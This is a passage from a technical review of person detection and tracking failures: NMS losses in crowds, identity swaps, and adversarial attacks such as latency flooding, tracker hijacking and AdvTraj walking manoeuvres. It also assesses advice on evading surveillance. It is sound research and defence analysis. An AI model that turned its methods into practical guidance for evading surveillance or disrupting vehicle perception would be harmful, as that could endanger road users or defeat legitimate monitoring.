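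*SlowTrack* (2023) extended the idea to the tracker. Its false boxes start new tracks, vanish, and reappear just before the tracker would delete those tracks. If the detector passes on at most D boxes per frame and the tracker keeps a lost track for R frames, the number of tracks can grow to about R × D, and the tracker may have to compare each of them with D new boxes. With 500 boxes and 30 frames, that is 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million comparisons per frame, compared with about 400 comparisons for a scene with 20 people.

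Some newer detectors, including YOLO26, don't use NMS, so phantom objects can't slow them down that way. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues attacked three such detectors in *TrackFlood* (2026) and found that their running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the trackers that use their output still slowed down. In *TrackShield* (2026), the same team measured SlowTrack's effect and proposed a defence. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested the attack physically by projecting patterns into driving scenes and filming them from the position of a moving car.

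| Attack | Form | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Altered video | Tracking step takes 140 ms per frame |
| TrackFlood, faint changes, with ByteTrack | Altered video | 1.09 to 1.47 times the normal total |
| TrackFlood, changes four times as strong | Altered video | Up to 13.5 times the normal total |
| SlowPerception | Projector | Average delay of 2.5 seconds |

ByteTrack never missed the 33-millisecond deadline with the faint changes, but another tracker, OC-SORT, missed it in every frame with the strong ones when paired with YOLOv10. The projector result is far more serious, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that SlowPerception caused collisions in 97% of trials with one driving system and simulator. These figures may not hold for other equipment. The *TrackFlood* paper cites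 a re-evaluation in which several published attacks on NMS lost most of their effect on different hardware. *SlowTrack* reports a crash rate of 95% but leaves open whether the attack would work physically.

The TrackShield defence limits how many new tracks can start, deletes young or poorly matched ones, and caps the number of comparisons. It cut the tracking step under attack from 140 milliseconds to 6, and lowered MOTA by about one point on normal video. However, the false boxes still reduce accuracy, so the system remains unreliable under attack.

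Capping the number of boxes has a worse drawback. With a limit of ten per frame, one detector in the *TrackFlood* tests could pass on only 42% of its normal detections. An attacker who knows the limit could try to give the phantoms higher scores than the real people, so that the cap removes the people. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that false detections can also distract the human operators of a surveillance system.

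### The advice to seek complex surroundings

The waterfall tip suits an older kind of surveillance system, which compares each frame with a picture of the empty scene and flags whatever has changed. Falling water changes in every frame, so the system must either raise constant alarms or ignore that part of the picture and anyone in it. A modern person detector responds to what a body looks like, so moving water alone shouldn't affect it much.

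A crowd is more likely than street traffic to distract a system that follows people, although a bus can hide somebody. Crowds would cause the most trouble for a single-target tracker that relies on a stored template, such as TransT, which was off target in about a third of the frames in the DiDi dataset. SAM 3 would be harder to distract. Tracking by detection gives each person a separate box, so a lookalike can't pull the tracker off its target in the same way, but the system may confuse the identities of people who dress alike.

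A crowd is also unlikely to overload the system. In the *TrackFlood* tests, ByteTrack needed only 3 milliseconds per frame on unaltered street video with about 23 detections per frame, running on a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles. In a check on six frames, random noise as strong as the faint attack barely changed the number of detections.

Unusual surroundings may hide a person from a pedestrian detector better than busy ones, because a busy street is one of the settings most familiar to it. Distance may help even more, so a person fleeing across a crowded square may gain more from reaching the far side than from the crowd. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) examined the errors of an older detector and found that it missed pedestrians mainly because they were small in the picture, while blur and low contrast explained little. The study measured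 contrast within the pedestrian's own box, so it did not test how well people blended into the background.

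## When two people in contact become one detection

People in a busy street usually hide each other only for a moment, but two people who hug, walk pressed together or carry one another can stay overlapped for as long as they like. A detector that looks for one box per body may then report only one person. *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) traces such misses to two causes. The detector may fail to separate the two people, or it may find both but lose one when NMS deletes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate.

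### One box around two bodies

Detectors such as Faster R-CNN report at most one person for each candidate region. During training, the program usually pairs a candidate with the annotated person whose box overlaps it most. Suppose two people's boxes are level, equally tall and 100 pixels wide, and the second starts 30 pixels to the right of the first. A candidate of the same size that starts 14 pixels to the right of the first box has an IoU of 0.75 with the first person's box and 0.72 with the second's, so the right answer is the first person. If the candidate moves 2 pixels further right, the right answer becomes the second person, although the picture inside it has hardly changed. Chu and colleagues argue that a network can't easily learn to give different answers for such similar inputs.

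*CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports that this confusion can make a detector treat several people as a single object or shift one person's box onto a neighbour. *Out of the Box* (2019), a paper on locating people's joints, describes the same problem with intertwined people, where one box has to stretch over two bodies. Ordinary training pictures contain few such cases. *Pose2Seg* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, fewer than 1% of people overlap somebody else with an IoU above 0.5.

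Benchmark scores don't show when a detector has drawn one box around two people. In the example, that box is 130 pixels wide, and its IoU with either person is 100/130, or 0.77. A benchmark that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 therefore counts one person as found and the other as missed, as it would if NMS had deleted a box.

### Two boxes, one deleted

Now suppose the detector does produce an accurate box for each person. If one box is s pixels to the side of the other, they share a width of 100 − s and together cover a width of 100 + s. The height cancels out, so

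IoU = (100 − s) / (100 + s)

At an offset of 60 pixels, the IoU is 40/160, or 0.25, and NMS with a limit of 0.5 keeps both people's boxes. At 30 pixels, the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, and NMS removes the box with the lower score. Raising the limit to 0.7 keeps both, but it also keeps two boxes 20 pixels apart around the same person, because their IoU is 0.67. NMS uses only the boxes' positions and scores, so it can't distinguish a duplicate from a second person.

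Chu and colleagues measured this trade-off on CrowdHuman, Shao and colleagues' dataset of crowded pictures. The log-average miss rate in the table is an average of a detector's miss rates at settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false boxes per picture, so surviving duplicates raise it sharply. The second column follows from the formula above.

| NMS limit | Offset needed to keep both 100-pixel boxes | Average precision | Log-average miss rate |
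|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 pixels | 72.3 | 48.5% |
| 0.4 | 43 pixels | 80.7 | 44.6% |
| 0.5 | 33 pixels | 85.8 | 42.9% |
| 0.6 | 25 pixels | 88.1 | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 18 pixels | 87.1 | 56.5% |
| 0.8 | 11 pixels | 82.8 | 68.5% |

No limit is best on both measures. Yang and colleagues got slightly better tracking with 0.8 than with 0.7, so the best limit also depends on the detector and how the system uses the boxes.

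When one person carries another, NMS may keep both boxes or remove one, depending on how much they overlap. A small child in an adult's arms might have a box of 40 by 60 pixels inside the adult's box of 70 by 170. Their IoU is about 0.20, so NMS keeps the child's box, and if the child is missing from the output, the detector itself failed to find them. If an adult rides on another's back, the carrier's box might be 60 by 170 and the rider's 60 by 120, with its top edge 20 pixels higher. Their IoU is then 0.53, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 removes one of the boxes.

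### When silhouettes merged

Older surveillance trackers had a cruder version of this problem because they didn't recognise bodies. They used background subtraction, which compares each frame with an image of the empty scene, and grouped neighbouring pixels that had changed into regions called blobs. Each blob counted as one object, so the tracker counted two people as one as soon as their silhouettes touched. Clasped hands or a shared shadow could be enough to join them.

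A typical blob tracker handled this with a few rules:

1. If the predicted positions of two tracks fall inside one blob, record a merge and follow the blob as a group.
2. Keep the colour histogram that each person had before the merge, and stop updating it.
3. If the group's blob later breaks in two, record a split and compare the colours of each new blob with the stored histograms.

These rules only work if the tracker has seen the people apart. It treats a couple who enter the picture arm in arm as one object until they separate, and even then the split looks much like one person putting down a suitcase. Some systems therefore estimated the number of people from the blob, by counting head-shaped bumps along its upper edge or comparing its area with that of one person at the same distance. A blob of 11,000 pixels where one person would fill 6,000 probably contains two people. The estimate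 fails when one person stands directly behind the other and adds almost nothing to the outline.

Detectors that recognise body shapes don't need a gap between silhouettes. In *Detection and Tracking of Occluded People*, an early attempt to handle overlap directly, Tang and colleagues (2012) trained one detector on both single people and pairs in which one person partly hides the other. When the detector recognised a pair, it predicted a box for each person.

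### How often overlapping people go missing

CrowdHuman has about 25,000 pictures from the internet, with an average of 22.6 people in each. The average picture contains 2.4 pairs of people whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5, and 0.33 pairs above 0.7. With a limit of 0.5, NMS would delete real people from many of these pictures even if the detector were perfect. The collectors discarded pictures with few people or little overlap, so the problem may be less common on an ordinary street. CityPersons, filmed from a car driving through cities, has only 0.32 pairs above 0.5 per picture.

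Chu and colleagues counted misses separately for people who overlap another person with an IoU above 0.5 and for everyone else. They compared a standard detector with their own, which can predict two people per location.

| Dataset | Detector | Missed, little or no overlap | Missed, IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdHuman | Standard | 15.0% | 35.1% |
| CrowdHuman | Two people per location | 13.9% | 25.4% |
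| CityPersons | Standard | 7.1% | 40.7% |
| CityPersons | Two people per location | 6.2% | 11.1% |

The standard detector missed overlapping people more than twice as often as other people on CrowdHuman and nearly six times as often on CityPersons, although the CityPersons figure rests on just 108 people. Overlapping people are also partly hidden, which would make them harder to find with any design. The second detector's improvement is therefore a better estimate of how much the one-person-per-location design and NMS contribute. It was about 10 of the 35 points on CrowdHuman and 30 of the 41 on CityPersons.

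*CrowdQuery* (Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner, 2025) gives more recent miss rates by degree of occlusion. Its model estimates each pedestrian's 3D position from a single camera. On STCrowd, a dataset of crowded scenes, the model missed 25.6% of people in full view, 34.3% of those up to half hidden and 42.4% of those more than half hidden. These rates include people the model found but placed too far from their true position, so they overstate how often it failed to detect someone.

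The newest count, from November 2026, comes from *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (Zhou and Jia, 2026), which ran a stock Faster R-CNN on 319 CrowdHuman pictures without training it on crowds. The detector missed 1,562 of 7,246 people, or 22%. The count does not separate people by overlap.

Progress on the log-average miss rate has nearly stopped. Shao and colleagues reported 50.4% for their best baseline in 2018, and Chu and colleagues reached 38.7% in 2020 by adding their method to a stronger detector. Dähling and colleagues got 39.0% in 2025, and *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) cites 38.9%, by a detector called RC-DETR, as the state of the art. Average precision kept rising over the same period, from about 91 to 94. Newer detectors evidently find more people overall, but they do little better when the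 setting allows almost no false boxes. (A rate of 39% doesn't mean that a working system misses 39% of people, since most systems tolerate more false boxes than the strictest settings in this average.)

### Hugging, wrestling and dancing

Crowd pictures mostly show people standing in front of one another without touching. OCHuman, the dataset that accompanies *Pose2Seg*, is closer to contact. It contains 8,110 people in 4,731 pictures. Each person overlaps another with an IoU above 0.5, and the average is 0.67. NMS with a limit of 0.5 would therefore remove at least one person from every overlapping pair, even with a perfect detector. A limit of 0.75 would still remove some people, because 32% overlap somebody by more than that.

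Khirodkar, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Harmony4D*, filmed pairs of people wrestling, dancing, hugging and practising martial arts with more than 20 cameras. They used the recordings to test models that reconstruct each body's shape in 3D. The best existing model, Multi-HMR, misplaced joints by 94 millimetres on average, compared with 61 on a general dataset. Another model's error fell from 108 to 48 millimetres after training on the new recordings, which suggests that much of the error was due to a lack of contact in the earlier training data. The gain may be smaller on other footage, because the test recordings were similar to the training ones. *CISyn* (2026) also reports that reconstruction gets sharply worse at close range, and provides 25,000 computer-generated sequences of colliding bodies for training.

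These results provide little evidence about detection itself, because Khirodkar and colleagues gave correct boxes to every model that needed them. Three models that find people by themselves had F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.93, where 1 would mean no missed people and no false detections. But a model that received correct boxes scored only 0.86, so the measure must also reflect errors in the reconstructed bodies. There is still no miss rate for ordinary person detectors during hugs or wrestling.

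### Lowering scores instead of deleting boxes

The simplest remedy keeps the second box but trusts it less. Soft-NMS, introduced by Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, replaces the deletion step with one of two rules:

new score = s · (1 − IoU), if the IoU exceeds the limit

new score = s · exp(−IoU² / σ), for every remaining box

where s is the old score and σ sets how gentle the reduction is. In the example with an offset of 30 pixels, a second person who scored 0.80 drops to 0.37 under the first rule, and to 0.45 under the second if σ is 0.5.

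On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the first rule raised average precision by 1.7 points across all 20 categories for both detectors tested. For people it rose by 4.1 points with one detector and 2.7 with the other, perhaps because people often stand close together. On CrowdHuman, Chu and colleagues found that Soft-NMS raised average precision from 85.8 to 88.2. But it recovered none of the missing people at a confidence threshold of 0.7, because the first rule lowers even a score of 1 to below 0.5 when the IoU is above 0.5. Soft-NMS is therefore more useful to a tracker such as ByteTrack, which also uses low-scoring boxes.

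Other methods use more information to choose which boxes to keep. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) accounts for local crowding and gains 1 to 2 points of average precision with a similar miss rate. Zhou and Jia trained a small model to rescore the candidate boxes of their stock detector, using each box's shape, its class probabilities and its agreement with the detector's normal output. Rescoring found 430 people the detector had missed but lost 110 it had found, while the number of unmatched boxes barely changed. At least 28% of the missed people therefore had a usable box that the detector had computed and then discarded. The confidence threshold, rather than NMS, may have removed some of those boxes, so this result doesn't show which cause matters more.

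### Predicting two people at one location

Chu and colleagues changed the detector so that each candidate region makes two predictions, each of which may be a person or background. Training tries both ways of pairing the two predictions with the two real people and uses the one with the smaller error, so the order of the predictions doesn't matter. A modified NMS then skips the overlap comparison between two boxes from the same region.

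The full improvement required both changes. Predicting two people raised average precision on CrowdHuman from 85.8 to 87.4 with ordinary NMS and to 90.3 with the modified NMS. A further step that corrects false predictions raised it to 90.7 and lowered the log-average miss rate from 42.2% to 41.4%. *Multi-Instance Pose Networks* (2021) applies a similar idea to skeletons. It predicts several skeletons per box and can recover a person whose own box is missing.

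Two predictions can't cover three people in a tight embrace, though such groups are rare even in CrowdHuman. A more common problem is that too little of the second body is visible for the network to recognise it. The method missed a quarter of heavily overlapping people.

### Visible bodies, heads and outlines

A full-body box includes the parts of a person that somebody else hides, so two people's boxes can overlap a lot. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and the person in front hides 70 pixels of the other's width. A box around only the visible part of the person behind is 30 pixels wide and sits next to the front person's box, so their IoU is zero instead of 0.54. R²NMS uses these visible-part boxes to remove duplicates, according to *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025). But in a hug, the hidden person's hand may appear on the far side of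 the other's back, so the box around their visible parts stretches across both bodies and the two boxes overlap again.

Heads are narrower than bodies and often remain separate when bodies overlap. *Double Anchor R-CNN for Human Detection in a Crowd* (2019) was an early attempt to detect heads and bodies together. But heads alone are not easier to detect than full bodies. In baseline tests by Shao and colleagues, one detector found 81% of heads and 90% of full bodies. Its log-average miss rates were 52.1% for heads, 55.9% for visible bodies and 50.4% for full bodies. Contact can also bring heads together or hide one behind the other.

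An outline mask marks exactly which pixels belong to a person. Since two people can't both be visible in the same pixel, their masks hardly overlap even when their boxes coincide. *Pose2Seg* finds the joints of everybody in the picture, groups them into skeletons, and uses each skeleton to guide a mask, so it doesn't need person boxes. *UniInst* (2022) produces masks without NMS, and its average precision on OCHuman was 6.4 points higher than that of CondInst, an earlier method.

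Masks depend on finding a boundary between the bodies, which is difficult where two black coats press together. An arm across somebody's waist can also split that person's mask, and a skeleton-based method may attach an elbow to the wrong body. For their own annotations, Khirodkar and colleagues predicted each person's joints from earlier frames and used them to mark which body a segmentation model should include and which it should exclude. They also combined many camera views, whereas a single surveillance camera provides only one, and people still checked the results by hand.

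### Detectors without NMS

Detectors in the DETR family avoid NMS by learning to produce one high-confidence box per person. Training pairs each annotated person with exactly one prediction and treats the remaining predictions as background. In principle, two people can then have nearly identical boxes without either box being deleted.

Wu, Sun and colleagues found in *Order Matters* (2026) that duplicates still occur, especially in dense scenes. Adding NMS to two such detectors on CrowdHuman changed their average precision by only −0.3 to +0.2 points, depending on the limit. The paper's method sorts predictions by confidence and similarity, then processes them in that order so that strong predictions can suppress their duplicates inside the network. This raised average precision by 1.1 points on one detector and 0.8 on the other.

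*CrowdQuery* gives the network a map of how crowded each part of the picture is. Each person adds a smooth hill to the map with a height of 1 at the centre of their box, so two people in almost the same place produce a peak near 2. On STCrowd, adding the map lowered the log-average miss rate of a basic NMS-free detector from 39.5% to 33.2%, and a stronger version reached 31.4%. The two-people-per-location detector from 2020, which uses NMS, reached 30.7%. Removing NMS means it can't delete a correct box, but this doesn't help the network predict a separate box for somebody it can barely see.

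### Deliberate contact

No published study appears to have tested whether deliberate body contact defeats a tracker. The idea that it does is an inference from these mechanisms and from pictures of people who weren't trying to hide.

Even if this worked, the detector would usually still keep one box for the pair. That would set off an alarm that responds to any person, but a system that counts people or follows a particular one could fail. The second box would also be hard to keep suppressed while the two people walk. If they sway so that the offset between their 100-pixel-wide boxes varies from 25 to 40 pixels, the IoU varies from 0.60 to 0.43. With an NMS limit of 0.5, the second box reappears whenever the offset exceeds 33 pixels, and two or three such frames in a row can start a track.

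A proper test would film the same pairs walking apart, close together without touching, and in contact. It would also need to save the detector's boxes before NMS, because the final output can't show whether the detector found the second person.

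## Lost tracks and swapped identities

After the detector draws a box around each of two touching people, the tracker has to match each box to the right track. It can lose or swap their identities at this step even if both boxes are correct.

### Predicting the next box

Most trackers predict positions with a Kalman filter, which combines a forecast with a noisy measurement. For each track, SORT's filter stores the centre, area and proportions of the box, and how fast the centre and the area are changing. Yang and colleagues compared several ways to describe the box and found that storing its width and height instead of its area and proportions improved tracking slightly.

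The forecast adds one frame's movement to the last position. When a new detection arrives, the filter moves the forecast part of the way towards it:

new position = predicted position + K · (detected position − predicted position)

K = P / (P + D)

P is the expected squared error of the prediction, and D is that of the detector's boxes. For example, if the filter predicts a person at 110 pixels, the detector finds them at 104, P is 12 and D is 4, then K is 0.75 and the new position is 105.5. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way. While a person is out of sight, P grows, so the first detection after a gap gets more weight than usual.

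The filter predicts positions well for people who walk steadily or slow down gradually. When somebody stops abruptly, it still uses their old speed, so it places them too far ahead until new detections correct it.

### Choosing the cheapest pairing

The tracker next scores every pairing of a track with a box. SORT uses 1 − IoU, so the score falls as the predicted and detected boxes overlap more. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairings with the lowest total score. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair 20 tracks with 20 boxes, but the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. According to *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025), SORT can process 260 frames a second.

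The lowest total isn't always the correct one. Suppose A hurries up behind B and stops abruptly, while B walks on a little faster than before. Their boxes are level, equally tall and 100 pixels wide. The filter predicts A at 110 and B at 85, but the detector finds A at 70 and B at 95. The costs are:

| | Box of A, at 70 | Box of B, at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Track of A, predicted at 110 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
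| Track of B, predicted at 85 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The correct pairing totals 0.57 + 0.18, or about 0.75. The swapped pairing totals 0.26 + 0.26, or about 0.52, so A and B swap identities. The lowest single value in the table is for B's correct match, and a program that made this match first would have kept both identities. The Hungarian algorithm instead chooses the pairing with the lowest total, and A's overshoot raises the total for the correct one. In the next frame, the filter starts from the wrong boxes, so its predictions fit the swapped identities.

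Some trackers use re-identification features to add a second cost for differences in appearance. In this example, that prevents the swap if the total appearance cost of the wrong pairings is at least 0.24 higher than that of the correct ones. The difference may well be that large if one person wears a black coat and the other a white one, but it may not be if both wear black.

The example also works only if the detector reports both people. Their boxes have an IoU of 0.60, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 would leave only one detection before linking began.

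### How long a lost track survives

Trackers differ in how long they keep a lost track. According to *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023), the original SORT allowed only one missed frame because its designers treated occlusion as rare. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to keep a lost track for two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames a second, and to count a new track only after detections in 6 consecutive frames. It notes that real systems often use smaller numbers for both.

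Remembering a lost track for longer only helps if the person reappears near the tracker's predicted position. Suppose a woman with a 100-pixel-wide box walks behind a pillar at 4 pixels a frame. If she stands still there for 15 frames before walking on, she comes out 60 pixels behind her predicted position. The predicted and actual boxes have an IoU of 0.25, so a tracker that requires at least 0.3 gives her a new number. If she turns back at once and reappears after 20 frames, the gap is 160 pixels and the boxes don't overlap at all. Wilson's advice to escape at right angles would probably work best while the person is hidden, because no detections correct the forecast then.

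Keeping lost tracks for longer also raises the risk of swapped identities. As a missing person's predicted position moves through a crowd, the tracker can assign their track to a stranger who happens to be standing there. Appearance features reduce this risk when people dress differently.

### Swapping identities by movement alone

AdvTraj, the attack by movement that Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, deliberately creates the situation of A and B to pass the attacker's number to a chosen target. At each step, the program looks for the movement that most reduces

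d(attacker's box, target's prediction) + d(target's box, attacker's prediction)

where d is the tracker's cost. This is the total for the swapped pairing. Standing next to the target isn't enough, because the correct pairing is then cheap as well. The attacker's own prediction also has to be wrong, and it has to land on the target.

The value of 1 − IoU is 1 for any two boxes that don't overlap, however far apart they are, so it gives the program no direction in which to move. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term for the distance between the boxes' centres, which draws the attacker towards the target from anywhere in the scene.

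The computed paths followed two patterns. An attacker who started behind the target caught up and then slowed down, as A did. One who started ahead let the target come level and then sped up. The researchers turned both patterns into simple manoeuvres for people who can't compute a path as they walk.

The researchers tested the computed paths in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 random starts in each of three settings. One setting had a surveillance camera high on a building. In the other two, a camera on a car filmed people walking across the car's path or alongside the car. Real people then tried the simple manoeuvres in similar settings. The table gives the results for the surveillance camera. The figures in brackets show how often the tracker confused two people whose paths crossed at random, without an attack.

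| Tracker | Uses appearance | Computed paths, simulation | People in similar clothes | People in different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | No | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | No | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
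| StrongSORT | Yes | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

From the car, the computed paths again succeeded every time against SORT, and between 45% and 85% of the time against the other trackers. People again reached at most 45%. That is well above chance, but the attack doesn't account for all of it, since the same tracker confused up to 20% of similarly dressed pairs without any attack. Most of the real-world percentages are based on about 40 trials, so a difference of 10 points between two trackers may be luck.

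The 45% maximum excludes DeepSORT, an older tracker that matches people mainly by appearance. Wang and colleagues report attack success rates of 50 to 75% against it. Even without an attack, DeepSORT confused 22.5 to 40% of pairs, so it was already unreliable when two people overlapped.

An attacker can lose their own number much more easily than pass it to someone else. In the surveillance trials with people, BoT-SORT and StrongSORT almost never assigned the attacker's number to the target, but they assigned the attacker a new number in 80% and 60% of attempts, respectively. An operator following a suspect by number would then lose the track rather than follow an innocent person. Wang and colleagues give no comparable figure for ordinary walking, so these rates don't show how many of the number changes the manoeuvres caused.

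### Why people did worse than the simulation

The simulated attacker had several advantages. The simulator gave the tracker an exact box for every person, even those hidden behind someone else, whom a real detector often misplaces or misses. The program also had the camera's position and angle, which it needed to calculate where each step would appear in the picture. The people in the real trials also knew where the camera was. Without this knowledge, an attacker can't easily tell when the two boxes overlap, because two people who are metres apart can overlap from one viewpoint and not from another.

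Frame rate may be another reason. The simulation ran at 10 frames a second and the real cameras at 30. If 100 pixels cover half a metre, a person moving at 2 metres a second travels 40 pixels between frames at the lower rate but only 13 at the higher one. In the example of A and B, an overshoot of 13 pixels would have put A's predicted position at 83, and the tracker would have made the correct pairing.

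The researchers also tested one simulated scene with Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Two pedestrians walked along a pavement in straight lines until the first stopped abruptly, which caused their identity number to pass to the second. Apollo joined the first person's past positions to the second person's track, predicted that the second person would step into the road, and made the car brake hard. This single case illustrates how a wrong identity can affect a car even when it detects everyone correctly.

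### Possible countermeasures

Wang and colleagues propose four kinds of countermeasure:

- Measure depth with several cameras or with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. Two people whose boxes overlap in the picture are often at different distances.
- Tune the motion model to expect sudden changes of speed. This could cause more identity errors in ordinary scenes, where most people do walk steadily.
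- Replace the standard Kalman filter with a method that can represent less regular movement, such as a particle filter, which follows many possible positions at once.
- Use appearance as well as position, and update the stored features carefully, because a box around one person may contain part of another.

The evidence comes from comparing existing trackers, not from testing any of these as an added defence. StrongSORT adapts its filter to the quality of each detection, fills short gaps with a smooth curve instead of a straight line, and uses appearance. People fooled it in only one of six combinations of setting and clothing, and then in 15% of trials. But the computed paths fooled it 77 to 85% of the time in simulation, where both pedestrians looked identical. Its resistance to people may therefore not extend to a robot or a car that can follow a computed path exactly.

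Different clothes helped BoT-SORT and StrongSORT the most. Deep OC-SORT also uses appearance, but it still failed in 20 to 32.5% of trials when one person wore black and the other white. Evidently, a tracker can store appearance features and still give them too little weight when two people overlap.

### Hiding a box and shifting a box

Jia and colleagues calculated the 98% threshold for hiding from a tracker using a track memory of 60 frames. Hiding an object in 59 of those frames, or 98.3%, isn't enough, because a single detection can revive the track. For a tracker that deletes lost tracks after 5 frames, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4/5, or 80%.

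The printed clothes that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested had an average success rate above 98% against an undefended detector. But the test did not count detection boxes that scored below 0.5, and some trackers use those boxes to continue a track.

Shifting a box can take far less time, because the attack uses the tracker's prediction. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. A computed pattern on a car makes the detector delete the real box and report a false one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to match the track, so the filter estimates that the car is moving sideways. By the time the attack stops, the predicted position is too far from the car for the real box to match it.

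For example, suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays at horizontal position 200, and the tracker accepts matches with an IoU of at least 0.3. The attack puts a false box at 160, which has an IoU of 0.43 with the prediction. If the filter follows the detector completely, the track moves to 160 with a speed of −40 pixels a frame, so the next prediction is 120. The real box at 200 has an IoU of only 0.11 with that prediction, so the match fails after one attacked frame.

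If the filter instead applies half of each correction to both position and speed, the prediction after the first false box is 160, and the real box still matches. A second false box at 120 brings the next prediction to 100, where the predicted box no longer touches the real one. A filter that gives less weight to each detection is therefore harder to hijack but slower to follow a real change of direction.

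With the recommended settings, the false track can continue for two seconds after the attack ends, and the real car is missing from the output for the 0.2 seconds needed to confirm a new track. A parked car could seem to pull out in front of traffic, or a car ahead could seem to leave the lane.

The team tested this on 20 driving clips, chosen by hand from a random sample of 100, with the detector YOLOv3. Hijacking took two to three attacked frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three. With one attacked frame, it succeeded in 30 to 50% of cases at two common filter settings. Merely hiding the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time until the attack had lasted as long as the tracker keeps a lost track.

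These tests altered recorded video and targeted cars, so they don't show how well a printed pattern would hijack a person's track. Wang and colleagues report that researchers in follow-up work questioned whether the attack is practical, because one pattern has to remove the real box and create the false one at the same time.

Other identity attacks also depend on changing the video. Tracklet-Switch adds faint changes to frames in which two pedestrians cross, disturbing both the positions of their boxes and their appearance features. The F&F attack deletes the real box and surrounds the person with false ones, so that a false track takes over when the real box returns, but it did poorly against trackers that use appearance. Both methods require access to the video feed, whereas AdvTraj only requires somebody to walk in front of the camera. PapMOT, described in a survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues,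 attacks identity matching with a printed patch, which places it between the two approaches.

### Dancers in matching clothes

Trackers also mix up people who aren't trying to fool them. *DanceTrack* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) presents 100 internet videos, mostly of group dancing, in which people wear similar clothes and often change places. The paper compares trackers on these videos and on MOT17, a standard set of street scenes. The MOTA score mainly reflects how well a tracker finds people, and the IDF1 score reflects how well it keeps their identities.

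| Tracker | MOTA, streets | MOTA, dancers | IDF1, streets | IDF1, dancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT | 73.7 | 82.2 | 72.3 | 40.8 |
| ByteTrack | 80.3 | 89.6 | 77.3 | 53.9 |
| OC-SORT | 78.0 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 54.6 |

All three systems found the dancers more reliably than the pedestrians, perhaps because the dance videos contain far fewer people. But the systems' identity scores were 23 to 32 points lower on the dance videos.

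To rule out detection errors, Sun and colleagues gave simple linking methods perfect boxes. Matching people only by how much their boxes overlapped between frames gave an IDF1 of 97.8 on the street scenes but 63.5 on the dancers. Adding a Kalman filter raised the dancers' score to 71.3. Then adding appearance features lowered it to 60.5, because people in matching costumes had features too similar to tell apart.

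Speed doesn't explain the difference, because a dancer's box overlapped its own position in the previous frame about as much as a pedestrian's did. But overlapping dancers swapped sides much more often than overlapping pedestrians, and each crossing gives the tracker another chance to pair the boxes wrongly. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of similar clothes from that of frequent crossings.

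### The best current scores

DanceTrack scores have risen a great deal since 2021. Researchers now mostly compare trackers by HOTA, which combines a detection score (DetA) with an association score (AssA), which measures how consistently each person keeps one identity. HOTA is roughly √(DetA × AssA), so poor linking lowers it even when detection is good, whereas MOTA can stay high.

The system in *LiAM-SAM* (Francisco, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) has the best HOTA score. It adds a detector and a set of memory rules to SAM 2, the video model that marks a target's pixels.

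| Tracker | DetA | AssA | HOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 71.0 | 32.1 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| MOTIP | 80.4 | 60.4 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
| SAM2MOT | 79.7 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 83.9 |
| LiAM-SAM | 87.3 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 83.6 |

*SAM2MOT* (2025) also builds on SAM 2 and has a slightly higher IDF1, but Francisco and colleagues point out that its developers tuned its thresholds for each video afterwards, which a live system can't do. Even in the two best systems, association is weaker than detection. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) is an exception. It has a generative model paint each person in a lasting colour, and its AssA of 44.1 is higher than its DetA of 37.6, but only because it detects people so poorly.

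LiAM-SAM's rule for overlapping people reduces its identity errors the most. When two outlines overlap strongly, the program compares their recent paths. If the paths are almost the same, it treats the outlines as duplicates of one person and drops the newer track. If the paths are distinct, it keeps both tracks but doesn't store the current picture of the less reliable one, so a mixture of two bodies can't corrupt the memory. On the validation videos, this rule cut identity switches from 13,407 to 1,456. The plain combination of SAM 2 and a detector had made 36,210.

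Better linking accounts for much of the progress. When Francisco and colleagues used the same detector as ByteTrack, with no further training, their system still reached an IDF1 of 83.3, 29 points above ByteTrack. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller gain from linking when they compared trackers. However, SAM 2 also improves the position of each detection with its outlines, in addition to linking boxes.

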